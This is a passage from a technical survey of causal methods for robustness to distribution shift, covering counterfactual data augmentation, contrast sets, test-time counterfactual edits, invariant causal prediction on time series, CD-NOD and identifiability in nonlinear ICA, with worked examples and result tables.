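Veitch and colleagues also connect invariance to performance when the common cause or the selection rule changes while the causal relations and label frequencies stay the same. Under further assumptions about the causal structure, the invariant predictor with the lowest training loss also has the lowest loss of all invariant predictors after such a change. A predictor that isn't invariant may still do better. For example, enthusiastic reviewers might write longer, more detailed reviews, which readers find helpful on every website. An invariant predictor can't use review length,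 because sentiment affects it.

### Asking a person about altered examples

Deng and Jia (2022), in *Counterfactual Supervision-based Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, use altered examples to check which features a classifier has learned. An information bottleneck limits how much information about the input a representation keeps. Their method, CSIB, has four steps:

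1. Among linear classifiers with a sufficiently low training error, find the one whose representation has the lowest entropy, i.e. the least information.
2. Separate the directions in the input that this representation uses from those it ignores.
3. Take one example and make two versions of it, with the used directions set to large negative values in one and large positive values in the other. Keep the ignored directions as they were, and ask a person to label both versions.
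4. If the labels are the same, discard the used directions and start again with the rest. If they differ, keep the classifier.

In one of the paper's examples, comparing environments can't reveal the spurious feature. The stable feature takes the values ±2, ±3 and ±4, and its sign determines the label. The spurious feature is ±1 in one training environment and ±0.5 in the other, and its sign also always matches the label. A classifier that uses only the spurious feature makes no training errors and satisfies IRM's condition. The bottleneck favours this classifier, because two possible values carry less information than six. If the spurious feature's sign reverses in a new environment, the classifier is always wrong. In CSIB, a person labels two versions of an input that differ only in the spurious feature. Both get the same label, so the method discards that feature.

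Deng and Jia prove that CSIB finds the stable features in linear classification under several kinds of spurious correlation, even with a single environment. Their assumptions include a gap between the two classes along the stable features. The method requires a person's judgement in every round, and in practice it minimises the representation's variance instead of its entropy, which is hard to optimise. Its accuracy on Colored MNIST was 60%, compared with 10% for ERM and 20% for IRM.

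The test in step 4 could fail if the classifier mixes stable and spurious features. In the running regression, ERM uses the single direction (0.09, 0.91). Moving an example far along this direction changes X1 as well as X2, so a person would report different values of Y and the method would keep the mixed direction. With images, extreme values may also produce a picture nobody can label.

### How people make pairs and what else they change

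Repeated images of one object are often already available, and they can protect against changes that nobody thought to specify. But two photographs of the same person may also differ in pose, lighting and clothing. When Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen repeated their glasses experiment with groups of different photographs of the same person, the error under reversed image quality was 28%, compared with 13% when the grouped images differed only in quality.

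Small unintended changes matter most when the penalty is strong. Suppose someone editing the running regression data changes X2 by 4 in every pair but accidentally shifts X1 by 0.1 as well, up in half the pairs and down in the other half. The two differences, (0.1, 4) and (−0.1, 4), are linearly independent, so requiring equal outputs for every pair would force both weights to zero. The table gives the weights at s = 10 when the training loss includes λ times the average squared difference between the paired predictions.

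| λ | Weight on X1 | Weight on X2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.06 |
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.007 |
| 10,000 | 0.09 | 0.0001 |

The edits change the spurious feature, X2, far more than the stable feature, X1. A moderate penalty therefore removes most of X2 and keeps X1, but a very strong penalty removes both.

*Human editing* gives more control. Teney, Abbasnejad and van den Hengel used data from Kaushik and colleagues, who asked crowdworkers to edit film reviews so that the sentiment reversed. For another task, workers edited one of two sentences to change whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Editors can introduce odd wording along with the intended change. Teney and colleagues suspect that the edited sentence pairs were unnatural, which would explain why simply adding them to the training data reduced accuracy on a different dataset. Swapping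 adjectives from fixed lists, as Veitch and colleagues did, is cheaper than paying editors but covers only one way of expressing sentiment.

*Masking* creates label-changing pairs from existing annotations. Teney, Abbasnejad and van den Hengel used photographs in which an image-generation network had erased a marked object and filled in the gap, and removed that object from the labels. For questions about images, they hid the regions that people had looked at to find the answer, then marked every answer as wrong. These regions were known for only about 7% of the training examples. An erased object may leave a shadow or a blurred patch, and a network could learn to detect these traces instead of the object's absence.

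Generative models can change features that would be hard to edit by hand. *Counterfactual Generative Networks* (2021) builds images from separate components for shape, texture and background, so a researcher can change one while keeping the others. In its experiments with digits, generating several versions of an image from the same random starting values helped, perhaps because the stable feature is easier to recognise when it appears in several combinations.

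*Counterfactual contrastive learning* (2024) generates medical images as they might have looked from a different scanner. A classifier trained to recognise the scanner attributed 95% of the generated images to the new scanner in one dataset and 80% in another, where four of the five scanners each supplied less than 5% of the training images. This shows that the images resemble those from the new scanner, but not that every sign of disease was preserved.

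Matching the distribution of a new domain is not enough to produce a valid pair. Suppose X1 has variance 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. Multiplying every value by √2 gives the right distribution, but so does multiplying by −√2, which turns a value of 2 into −2.8 instead of 2.8. Zhou, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Characterizing Domain Counterfactuals For Invertible Latent Causal Models*, warn that simple translation between domains can produce invalid counterfactuals for similar reasons. Their bound on the error has one term for how well the model fits the data and another for how many causal mechanisms the model allows to change. It assumes that the hidden variables can be recovered exactly from the observations and that only a few mechanisms differ between domains.

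Language models can edit the examples instead of people. A researcher might instruct one to reverse the sentiment of a review, or to keep the sentiment and change the film's genre. A separate classifier then labels each rewritten review, and the researcher discards those whose label differs from the intended one. This check finds many failed edits, but it doesn't detect other changes, such as a more formal tone or greater length. It can also remove the most useful examples. If the classifier was trained on reviews in which horror films usually had negative ratings, it may label a positive horror review as negative, and the researcher would then discard an example that breaks the spurious correlation.

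## What counterfactual augmentation has achieved in experiments

Most experiments on counterfactual augmentation in text use pairs of examples in which an edit changes the label. Training on edits written by people has made sentiment classifiers more accurate on reviews from new sources. Results are more mixed for tasks that involve comparing two sentences, and for edits written by language models.

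### Film reviews with the sentiment reversed

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, collected the edited film reviews mentioned earlier. Crowdworkers were asked to reverse the sentiment of IMDb reviews, keep them coherent and make no unnecessary changes. Two workers edited each review. The researchers inspected every edited version, rejected about 2%, and randomly kept one per review, leaving 1,707 pairs for training and 488 for testing.

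A worker might replace "captivating" with "mind numbing" or change the star rating, but would normally leave "horror" alone. The word is therefore associated with negative sentiment in the original reviews and positive sentiment in their edited versions, so it no longer predicts sentiment once the two sets are combined.

The table gives the accuracy of two models on both kinds of review. One is a linear classifier, which gives each word a weight. The other is BERT, a neural network already trained on a large amount of other text.

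| Training reviews | Linear, original | Linear, edited | BERT, original | BERT, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original | 80.0% | 51.0% | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| 1,700 edited | 58.3% | 91.2% | 80.4% | 90.8% |
| 1,700 original and 1,700 edited | 83.7% | 87.3% | 88.5% | 95.1% |
| 3,400 original | 85.1% | 54.3% | 90.2% | 86.1% |
| 19,000 original | 87.8% | 60.9% | 93.2% | 88.3% |
| 19,000 original and 1,700 edited | 87.8% | 76.2% | 93.2% | 93.9% |

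When trained only on original reviews, the linear classifier did no better than guessing on edited ones. Adding 1,700 more original reviews raised its accuracy on edited reviews by 3 points, while adding the edited versions raised it by 36. BERT had much less trouble with edited reviews to begin with, and training on them helped it less. On original reviews, where conditions had not changed, both models did slightly better with extra originals than with edits.

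Some of the gain on edited reviews may come from learning how the workers write, since BERT could tell edited reviews from original ones 77% of the time. Text from other sources makes a fairer test. Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, ran this test on Amazon product reviews, Twitter posts and Yelp business reviews, with equal numbers of positive and negative examples. They also tried four automatic methods for reversing sentiment, all of which predate today's language models. The table gives BERT's accuracy.

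| Training data | Amazon | Twitter | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,400 original reviews | 80.0% | 72.6% | 84.3% |
| Original reviews and human edits, 3,400 in total | 83.3% | 82.8% | 86.6% |
| Original reviews and automatic edits, best of four methods | 78.4% | 79.3% | 84.7% |

Training with human-edited reviews beat training with the same number of original reviews for all four kinds of classifier on all three sources. According to the paper, automatic edits also "often" beat original reviews, but they did so in only 8 of its 48 comparisons. Automatic edits that do a poor job of reversing the sentiment can be worse than no edits.

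These comparisons use datasets of equal size but unequal cost. Workers took about five minutes per edit and received $0.65, so editing each training review twice cost about $2,200. The tests on other sources compared the edits with 3,400 original reviews, although 19,000 labelled IMDb reviews were already available, so they don't show whether the edits were worth the money.

### Sentence pairs and the hypothesis shortcut

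The workers also edited sentence pairs from SNLI, a large dataset for natural language inference. The task is to decide whether one sentence (the premise) implies the other (the hypothesis), contradicts it or does neither. For each pair, workers rewrote the hypothesis to fit each of the other two labels, then did the same with the premise. Three other workers checked every new label. The researchers settled any disagreements themselves and discarded about 9% of the data.

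SNLI has a well-known shortcut that often lets a model predict the label from the hypothesis alone, because the people who wrote the hypotheses had habits such as using "nobody" in contradictions. A network given only the hypotheses scored 69.0% on the original test set, where always predicting the most common label would score 34.7%.

On pairs with an edited premise, the same network scored 15.4%, far worse than guessing. Suppose it gives the original label for 69% of the hypotheses. Its answer stays the same when the premise changes, so it is wrong on both edited pairs for each of those hypotheses. For the other 31%, its answer matches one of the two new labels, so it is right half the time and its expected accuracy is about 15.5%. When Kaushik and colleagues trained the network on original and edited pairs together, its accuracy on the original test set fell to 44.0%, because the edits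 had made the hypothesis alone a much weaker predictor of the label.

The table gives BERT's accuracy when it could read both sentences.

| Training pairs | Original | Edited premise | Edited hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,670 original | 72.2% | 39.7% | 59.5% |
| 8,300 original | 77.8% | 44.6% | 66.1% |
| 8,300, mostly edited | 73.5% | 64.6% | 69.6% |
| 500,000 original | 90.4% | 54.3% | 74.3% |

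With the same number of training pairs, using edited data raised accuracy by 20 points on edited premises but lowered it by 4 points on original pairs. Training on the full SNLI training set gave higher accuracy than training on the edited data for original pairs and edited hypotheses, and lower accuracy only for edited premises.

All these test pairs came from SNLI or from the same group of editors. In the experiment by Teney, Abbasnejad and van den Hengel described earlier, simply adding the edited sentence pairs to the training data reduced accuracy on a different inference dataset, so removing a known shortcut from the training data did not make the model better at inference in general.

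### Testing the explanation with random words

Kaushik and colleagues use a small linear model to explain why editing helps. A hidden common cause influences two features, x1 and x2, but only x1 causes the label. If x1 is measured exactly, least squares gives x2 no weight. If x1 is measured with noise, x2 gets some weight because it contains information about the true x1.

If every coefficient in the model is 1 and every noise term has variance 1, the weights on x1 and x2 are 1 and 0 without measurement noise. Measurement noise of variance 1 on x1 changes the weights to 0.6 and 0.2, and adding noise of variance 8 to x2 as well changes them to 0.66 and 0.03. The researchers argue that a network's errors in interpreting the text act like measurement noise, which would explain why it also uses words like "horror". Editing x1 separately from x2 breaks the link between x2 and the label, so x2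 gets no weight even if x1 is noisy.

The model can be tested by replacing words in the training data with random ones. If the words that editors changed correspond to x1, replacing them should reduce accuracy on new sources the most. Replacing the other words should reduce it less, and might even increase it. The table shows how accuracy changed when the researchers replaced all the words of one kind in the film reviews used for training.

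| Model | Words replaced | Change on IMDb | Change on Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | Those the editors changed | −11 points | −28.7 points |
| Linear classifier | All others | −10 points | +1.5 points |
| BERT | Those the editors changed | −18.4 points | −31.4 points |
| BERT | All others | −16.1 points | −13.6 points |

The first prediction held for both models. Replacing the words that editors had changed did more damage on Yelp than replacing the words they had left alone, even though the edited words were fewer. The hoped-for improvement was small for the linear classifier and absent for BERT, possibly because BERT had learned from ordinary text and these training reviews consisted mostly of random words.

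The results for inference were similar. With BERT, replacing the words that people had marked as important lowered accuracy on a second inference dataset from 75.6% to 53.3%, while replacing the other words lowered it only to 70.8%. This comparison is less convincing because it used only examples with at least ten marked words, and in many of them the marked words outnumbered the others.

When the important words were selected using a network's attention weights or the gradients of its output, the pattern mostly disappeared. A network that relies on "horror" may well assign it high importance, so this method can't replace a person's judgement about which words should matter.

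### Contrast sets

A contrast set uses counterfactual pairs for testing instead of training. Each pair contains a test example and a slightly edited version with a different label. A model that relies on a feature the edit left unchanged tends to give both the same label, and so gets one wrong.

The usual score is consistency, the share of pairs in which the model gets both examples right. Accuracy only sets limits on it. For example, BERT trained on 1,700 original film reviews had 87.4% accuracy on original reviews and 82.2% on edited ones. Its consistency could be anywhere from 69.6%, if it never got both reviews in a pair wrong, to 82.2%, if it also got the edited version wrong whenever it got the original wrong.

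A contrast set tests only the changes its editors thought of making. If they always reverse sentiment by swapping adjectives, a high score doesn't show that a model can recognise sarcasm. The score is also less informative when the training pairs come from the same editors or the same program, because the model can learn patterns specific to their edits.

### Pairs written by language models

Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, used a language model to produce edited SNLI pairs on a much larger scale. The first step was to find two-word phrases in the hypotheses that predict a label, using the score

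log(count of the phrase with the label) · log(P(label given the phrase) / P(label))

The top phrase for contradiction was "nobody is", which occurred 1,784 times, always with that label. The language model gpt-5-mini then rewrote the premises of examples that contained such phrases. In one example, the premise is that two boys are jumping on a trampoline, and the hypothesis is that they are outside. Adding "inside" to the premise turns the hypothesis from true to false. The wording of the hypothesis never changes, so each phrase occurs equally often with the old label and the new one.

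Two language models judged each edit, and only edits that both accepted went into the dataset. One judge was gpt-5-mini, which had also made the edits and may have missed some of its own errors. Román Jaimes also checked the validation set by hand. The edited data contained 14,631 training pairs and 468 validation pairs.

The experiments used a small network, ELECTRA-Small, that had already been trained on SNLI. "Mixed training" combined the pairs with an equal number of ordinary examples and drew new ordinary examples for each pass through the data.

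| Further training | Original validation set | Contrast set | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.4% | 81.6% | 63.5% |
| Pairs only | 84.1% | 90.4% | 81.0% |
| Mixed training | 88.4% | 90.3% | 81.0% |

Mixing ordinary examples with the edited ones prevented most of the drop in performance on the original data without reducing the gain on the contrast set.

The 17.5-point gain in consistency is the 8.7-point gain in accuracy counted in another way. Before the extra training, the network made about 172 errors on the 936 examples, and about 171 of the 468 pairs contained an error, so nearly every error was in a different pair. The same was true afterwards. When errors are spread out like this, removing one raises consistency by twice as much as it raises accuracy, because there are half as many pairs as examples.

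The contrast set also came from the same program as the training pairs and targeted some of the same phrases. Every edited example was an implication or a contradiction, so only a sixth of the contrast set had the third label, "neutral", compared with a third of SNLI. A network could improve its score partly by choosing "neutral" less often. The experiment had no control with the same amount of extra training on ordinary examples. Such a control would have shown how much the extra training itself contributed, though it would not have removed the problem with "neutral". There was also no test on another inference dataset.

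In *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) instead tested on examples edited by people. Three language models wrote counterfactuals in six languages for two tasks: inference and sorting sentences into seven topics, such as sports and health. The researchers then trained a multilingual version of BERT with and without these counterfactuals. The table gives the accuracy in English after training on English data.

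| Source of the counterfactuals | Topics, ordinary test | Topics, human edits | Inference, ordinary test | Inference, human edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.8% | 68% | 68.7% | 38% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 82.8% | 82% | 69.9% | 26% |
| Gemma3-27B | 85.9% | 86% | 71.7% | 34% |
| Llama3.3-70B | 83.8% | 82% | 70.9% | 34% |

On human-edited examples, augmentation raised accuracy by 14 to 18 points for topics but lowered it by 4 to 12 points for inference. These test sets probably had only 50 examples per language, since every score on them is an even percentage, so a fall from 38% to 34% would be a difference of two answers. When the researchers trained on all six languages and used translations of the English counterfactuals, the score for English inference rose from 38% to 40%. The gain on topics is more convincing than the loss on inference, but augmentation also doubled the training set,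 and the researchers did not test adding the same number of ordinary examples instead.

Label errors may explain part of the difference between the tasks. The language model that wrote each counterfactual also supplied its training label, and nobody checked these labels. Wang and colleagues tested the edits by measuring how often they changed the prediction of a separately trained BERT model. In English, 87% to 92% of the topic edits did, but only 43% to 51% of the inference edits. Replacing a few nouns can change a sentence's topic, whereas changing the relation between two sentences requires understanding both. Some edits only added "not", produced self-contradictory text or left the original unchanged. Removing unchanged copies and texts in the wrong language improved the results overall, though not equally in every language.

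When an edit changes a classifier's prediction, the new prediction is also an unreliable label for the edited text. If a classifier is biased against horror films, as in the earlier example, changing "horror" to "romance" may reverse its prediction without changing the sentiment of the review. The edit helps explain the classifier because it reveals what the classifier relies on, but training on the edited review with the reversed label would strengthen the spurious correlation.

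Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MACRO*, trained language models to prefer small edits that change their own predictions. The share of edits that did so was about 13% higher on average than with step-by-step prompting. These edits may be better explanations, but this measure doesn't show whether they would be better training data.

### Editing the input when the model is already trained

People who use a language model often can't retrain it. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, therefore edit each input when the model makes a prediction. Their edits are label-preserving. For example, to predict a person's occupation from a biography without relying on gender, an editor produces a version with male names and pronouns and another with female ones. The prediction is then a weighted average:

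prediction = Σ_s w_s · (the model's probability for the version with shortcut value s)

The weights add up to 1. They must not depend on which version the user supplied, or the original shortcut would still affect the result.

The theory assumes that the label influences the text only through its relevant content, and that only the relation between the label and the shortcut changes. Under these assumptions, and if the model has learned the training distribution correctly, each shortcut value shifts the log-odds of the correct prediction by a constant:

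λ(s) = log [ P(s given label 1) / P(s given label 0) ]

Suppose that attorneys and paralegals are equally common in the training data, and that 95% of the attorneys are men and 95% of the paralegals are women. If the relevant content of a biography implies a 70% chance that the person is an attorney, the model gives 98% for the male version and 11% for the female version. The simple average is 54%, which is closer to 50% than the correct 70%, but equal weights never change the order in which the method ranks different biographies.

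The right weights are the probabilities of each gender given the relevant content. Here they are 0.68 and 0.32, and the weighted average is exactly 70%. The user can't calculate these weights without the training data, so Matton and colleagues estimate them from the probability the language model assigns to each version of the text. This works only if the language model's probabilities reflect the same training data as its predictions, and if the editor doesn't make one version less natural than the other. Their full method uses equal weights if it finds signs of a problem or if the shortcut has little effect.

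They tested the method on biographies and on solutions to mathematics problems. Each mathematics prompt included the user's opinion of the solution, which a language model might repeat. They fine-tuned six language models on data in which the shortcut matched the label about 95% of the time, then reversed this relation in the test data. They also tested the models without fine-tuning. The table gives the average AUC, for which random guessing scores 0.5. The models in the fine-tuned columns had learned to predict both the input text and the label.

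| Method | Mathematics, fine-tuned | Biographies, fine-tuned | Mathematics, not fine-tuned | Biographies, not fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 0.062 | 0.271 | 0.113 | 0.762 |
| Shortcut deleted | 0.659 | 0.919 | 0.619 | 0.785 |
| All versions, equal weights | 0.700 | 0.913 | 0.609 | 0.792 |
| All versions, estimated weights | 0.745 | 0.930 | 0.621 | 0.793 |
| Fine-tuned on balanced data | 0.688 | 0.938 | – | – |

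Without edits, the models followed the user's mistaken opinion and so ranked the mathematics solutions almost in reverse order, even without fine-tuning on misleading data. Most of the improvement came from deleting the opinion. Estimated weights added a little when the models had learned to predict the input text. When fine-tuning covered only the labels, estimated weights did worse than equal ones, with an AUC of 0.814 instead of 0.945 on the biographies, and the checks correctly selected equal weights.

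Opinions are easy to edit by rule, and another language model, Claude Opus, rewrote the gender references. Other shortcuts are harder to separate from the content. A reward model, which scores a language model's answers during training, may learn to give long answers higher scores, but it is hard to make an answer much longer without adding information or repetition. The user also has to know the shortcut and its possible values beforehand, and the model has to process every version of each input.

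### When edited examples beat ordinary ones

Label-changing edits can do harm even when every label is correct, if they leave relevant features unchanged. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* shows that least squares then treats those features as spurious. To see when this matters, suppose the label is +1 or −1, and that two stable features and one spurious feature each equal the label plus independent noise of variance 1. The table gives the accuracy of three classifiers when the spurious feature behaves as in training, carries no information about the label, or reverses.

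| Training data | As in training | No information | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary examples | 95.8% | 87.6% | 71.8% |
| With edits to both stable features | 92.1% | 92.1% | 92.1% |
| With edits to only one stable feature | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |

Complete edits are better than ordinary data as soon as the spurious feature stops helping, whereas incomplete edits are better only if that feature becomes misleading. Contrast sets are designed to make spurious features misleading, because they change the label while keeping those features the same. The same features may not be misleading in a new dataset, so a method can do well on a contrast set and still lose accuracy elsewhere.

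People's edits are often incomplete in this sense. One worker made a review negative by putting "deep" and "realistic" in quotation marks and adding "who are they kidding?". Both words then appear in the positive original and the negative edit, so a classifier that only counts words learns to ignore them, although they are usually good evidence of a positive review. When two workers edited the same film review, the places they changed overlapped by only about 26% on average. Collecting several different edits of each review should cover more of the relevant features, but it would cost more.

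The edits to film reviews evidently covered enough sentiment language to help models on text from other sources. Natural language inference is harder to cover because almost any word can change the relation between two sentences. Editing a known shortcut directly avoids this problem because it leaves the relevant content unchanged, but it protects only against that shortcut.

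## Using change over time to find causes and hidden variables

Many datasets record dates but not environments. If the distribution of the data changed over that time, an analyst can compare earlier examples with later ones, much as ICP and IRM compare data from different hospitals or laboratories.

Suppose s in the running regression example rises steadily from 10 to 20 over a year. The regression on X1 alone keeps its weight of 1 all year, while the weights of the regression on both inputs change. Anyone who keeps the examples in time order can see this difference.

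### Choosing the window

To see how the weights change, the analyst has to estimate them separately in several time windows. Short windows contain few examples and give noisy estimates, while long windows average out the change. The table compares the weight on X2 in the first and last windows, assuming 10,000 examples spread evenly over the year.

| Number of windows | Examples per window | True difference in weight | Standard error of the difference | Difference in standard errors |
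|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5,000 | 0.020 | 0.005 | 4.1 |
| 4 | 2,500 | 0.031 | 0.007 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.038 | 0.011 | 3.4 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.043 | 0.036 | 1.2 |

Four windows give the clearest comparison here. With 100 windows, the first and last differ by almost the full amount, but the noise is nearly as large as that difference. Fitting a trend through all 100 estimates would recover much of the lost precision, but only if the analyst guesses the shape of the change correctly. If s instead alternated between 10 in summer and 20 in winter, year-long windows would all have the same average s and would not show the change.

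Noise can also make a stable relation look unstable. In a window of 100 examples, the estimated weight on X1 has a standard error of about 0.1, which is more than twice the true change in the weight on X2. A plot of the estimates over time would therefore show the stable weight moving more than the unstable one. The analyst needs a test that accounts for chance variation.

### A test for relations that hold at all times

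*Invariant Causal Prediction for Sequential Data*, by Pfister, Bühlmann and Peters, provides such a test. It calls a set of predictors invariant if one linear regression describes Y at every time t:

Y_t = β · (predictors in the set at time t) + noise_t

The noise must be Gaussian with a constant variance, independent from one time to the next, and independent of the predictors. The predictors may change in any way, even from one observation to the next. As in ICP, the method tests every subset of the predictors and returns the variables found in every subset that passes.

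The test of a subset has three steps:

1. Fit one regression to the whole series and divide the residuals by their overall size.
2. Calculate a statistic that measures how much these scaled residuals differ between parts of the series.
3. Replace Y with simulated Gaussian noise many times, repeat the first two steps each time, and reject the subset if the real statistic is larger than, say, 95% of the simulated ones.

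If the subset is invariant, fitting the regression removes the effect of β, and the scaling removes the effect of the unknown noise variance. The simulated residuals then have the same distribution as the real ones, so the comparison is valid for any statistic. A poorly chosen statistic makes the test less likely to detect a change, but it doesn't increase the rate of false rejections.

To look for changes at unknown times, the analyst places a grid of possible change points on the series. Every stretch between two of these points, or between one of them and an end of the series, becomes a candidate environment, as does the whole series. Three grid points therefore give ten candidates. The method compares stretches that don't overlap, or each stretch with the rest of the series, and uses the largest difference or the sum of the differences as its statistic. The threshold already allows for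 the higher risk of a false alarm that many comparisons usually bring, because the simulated series used to set it go through the same comparisons.

Comparing only the mean and variance of the residuals over time can miss a change in the coefficients. In one of the paper's examples, Y equals X plus noise for the first 100 observations and −X plus noise for the next 100. The pooled regression has a slope of about zero, and its residuals have the same mean and variance in both halves, so a plot of them over time would show nothing unusual. Regressing the residuals on X in each half reveals the change, because the slopes are 1 and −1. Pfister and colleagues recommend testing for changes in the coefficients and in the residual variance separately, since a single combined statistic needs much more data to detect a small change in the coefficients. For gradual changes, they suggest fitting a smooth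 curve to the residuals over time.

Estimating the change points first and then running ordinary ICP on the resulting segments can go wrong, because the predictors may include effects of Y. Segments chosen by looking at the predictors can then distort the relation between Y and its causes, as the split on the sign of X2 did in the running example. Looking for change points in Y alone avoids this, but it can miss changes in the predictors that don't visibly affect Y.

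The method has the same guarantee as ICP, provided that the set of direct causes is invariant. A badly placed grid can make the method miss causes but doesn't weaken this guarantee. In simulations with 100 to 500 observations and two random change points, a grid of ten points did almost as well as a grid placed exactly on the true change points.

In another simulation, dividing a true environment further even helped. The series had 200 observations and changed after the 15th and the 30th. A grid with points at exactly those two changes identified one of the two causes in about 20% of runs. Adding grid points to the long final stretch raised this share considerably, because the sum then included more comparisons between that stretch and the short ones. With too many grid points, the estimates became too noisy and the share fell again.

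Like ICP, the method returns nothing in the original running example, because the variance of Y's noise changes. If that variance stays at 1 while the variances of X1 and the noise in X2 drift from 1 to 3, the method can return X1 without recorded environments.

In many real time series, Y also depends on its own past. Pfister and colleagues therefore add earlier values of all the variables to every regression. They then look for causes that act on Y within the same time step. Granger causality, the usual approach in economics, tests only whether one variable's past helps predict another, so it can't find such effects.

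They applied this version to monthly data from January 1999 to January 2017 to find out what moves the exchange rate between the euro and the Swiss franc. Six of the nine predictors described the Swiss National Bank's interest rate and balance sheet, and the others were Swiss output, euro-zone output and Swiss inflation. The average exchange-rate return and the regression coefficients were fairly stable over time, so only tests that respond to changes in variance could reject the empty set. When the regressions included four months of past values, three of the five tests selected the same two predictors at the 5% level: Swiss output and the share of foreign-currency investments in the bank's assets.

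Pfister and colleagues consider this plausible, because the bank buys foreign currency to weaken the franc. But they measured Swiss output in euros, adjusting it with the monthly exchange rate. The value in francs of the bank's foreign investments also depends on the exchange rate. So Y influences both selected predictors within the same month, which the method assumes doesn't happen. The researchers also chose the type of test after seeing which ones could reject the empty set, so the 5% error rate doesn't strictly apply. They present the analysis only as an illustration.

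### Time as a stand-in for unobserved changes

ICP is used to find the causes of one variable whose equation stays fixed. In *Causal Discovery from Heterogeneous/Nonstationary Data with Independent Changes*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) try to recover the causal links among all the variables, and allow any of the equations to change. Their method is called CD-NOD (constraint-based causal discovery from heterogeneous/non-stationary data).

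Ignoring such changes can produce false results. If the same economic policy affects two share prices and changes over the years, the prices will be correlated even if neither influences the other. Pooling datasets can also hide a causal direction that each dataset would reveal on its own. In one of the paper's examples, V2 equals 0.3 · V1 in one dataset and 0.7 · V1 in another, plus the same kind of non-Gaussian noise in both. Within each dataset, the residual is independent of V1, which shows that V1 is the cause. In the merged data, no single slope fits both parts, so the residual depends on V1 and can no longer be used to show that V1 is the cause.

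CD-NOD adds the time index to the data as an extra variable, C. Time doesn't cause anything itself, but it stands in for all the unobserved quantities that change with it, such as economic policy or the attention of a person in a brain scanner. The method assumes that these quantities are smooth functions of time. It starts with a link between every two variables, including C, and then removes links:

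1. If a variable is independent of C given some subset of the other variables, remove its link to C. The variables that keep this link are those whose mechanism (their distribution given their direct causes) changes over time.
2. If two variables are independent given some subset of the others, possibly including C, remove the link between them.

Huang and colleagues prove that with unlimited data, the remaining links are correct. The proof assumes that the observed independences result from the structure of the causal graph, not from coincidence.

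The links to C also help determine causal direction. Suppose that the mechanism of Y changes over time, and that Y is linked to a variable X that has no link to C. If X's distribution stays the same while Y changes, X is the cause of Y. If X's distribution also changes, but its distribution given Y does not, X is the effect.

This already gives a useful answer in the original running example, where sequential ICP returns nothing. The distribution of X2 given Y is the same all year, so CD-NOD removes the link between X2 and C but keeps the links between C and both X1 and Y. The overall distribution of X2 changes over the year, so CD-NOD infers that Y causes X2. Someone who expects interventions on the effects of Y would then know to leave X2 out of the predictors.

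The direction between X1 and Y is harder to determine because both have changing mechanisms. Here CD-NOD assumes that a cause's distribution and the mechanism that produces its effect change independently. The table shows what happens if the variances of X1 and of Y's noise each switch between 10 and 20 on separate schedules.

| Variance of X1 | Variance of Y's noise | Variance of Y | Slope of X1 on Y | Residual variance of X1 given Y |
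|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 20 | 0.50 | 5 |
| 20 | 10 | 30 | 0.67 | 6.7 |
| 10 | 20 | 30 | 0.33 | 6.7 |
| 20 | 20 | 40 | 0.50 | 10 |

The first two columns describe the model in the true direction, and knowing one of them gives no information about the other. The last three describe the reversed model, where the variance of Y exactly determines the residual variance of X1. That would be a strange coincidence if Y were the cause. CD-NOD measures this dependence in each direction and chooses the direction where it is weaker.

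In the original running example, the variance of X1 and the variance of Y's noise are both s, so they always change together. The dependence is then strong in both directions. CD-NOD would attribute this to a hidden influence on both variables and leave the direction undecided.

Huang and colleagues estimate the distribution at each moment from all the observations, rather than cutting the series into windows. They give more weight to observations close in time and learn from the data how quickly this weight should fall. This replaces the choice of window with an assumption that the distribution changes smoothly, so the method may have trouble following abrupt changes. Doubling the length of the series also multiplies the computing time of each test by about eight.

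The paper applies CD-NOD to brain scans and to share prices in Hong Kong and the United States. *A Survey on Causal Discovery Methods for I.I.D. and Time Series Data* (2023) reports that the experiments found causal influences that varied with the state of the brain. It also reports that CD-NOD did better than other methods on precision (the share of reported links that are correct) and on a score that also counts missed links.

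A link between Y and time shows that the distribution of Y given its causes changes, but not whether the average changes or only the noise. In the running example only the noise changes, so "predict X1" is still right. If the average changed as well, even a predictor built on the true causes would go out of date.

### Why i.i.d. data cannot reveal hidden sources

Both methods choose among variables that somebody has measured. In video or brain recordings, the variables of interest are usually hidden, and each pixel or sensor shows a mixture of them. Independent component analysis (ICA) tries to recover these hidden variables, called sources, by assuming that they are independent of one another. In nonlinear ICA, an unknown invertible function f turns the sources z into the observations x:

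x = f(z)

The sources are identifiable if the distribution of x determines them, given unlimited data. With i.i.d. data and no restriction on f, it doesn't. Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, explain this with Gaussian sources. Suppose that z1 and z2 are independent and both have variance 1. The rotated variables

u1 = (z1 + z2)/√2 and u2 = (z1 − z2)/√2

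are also independent Gaussians with variance 1. A second model could take u1 and u2 as its sources and begin its mixing function by rotating them back. Both models give exactly the same distribution of x, so no amount of data can distinguish them. Sources with other distributions have the same problem, because one can reshape each of them into a Gaussian, rotate the results and reshape them again.

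Change over time can rule out the rotation. Suppose the variance of z1 later rises to 4 while that of z2 stays at 1. The true sources are still independent, but u1 and u2 now have a correlation of 0.6. Requiring the sources to be independent in both periods therefore eliminates the second model. This only works if the two variances change differently. If both rose to 4, u1 and u2 would still be independent, so the ambiguity would remain.

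### Time-contrastive learning

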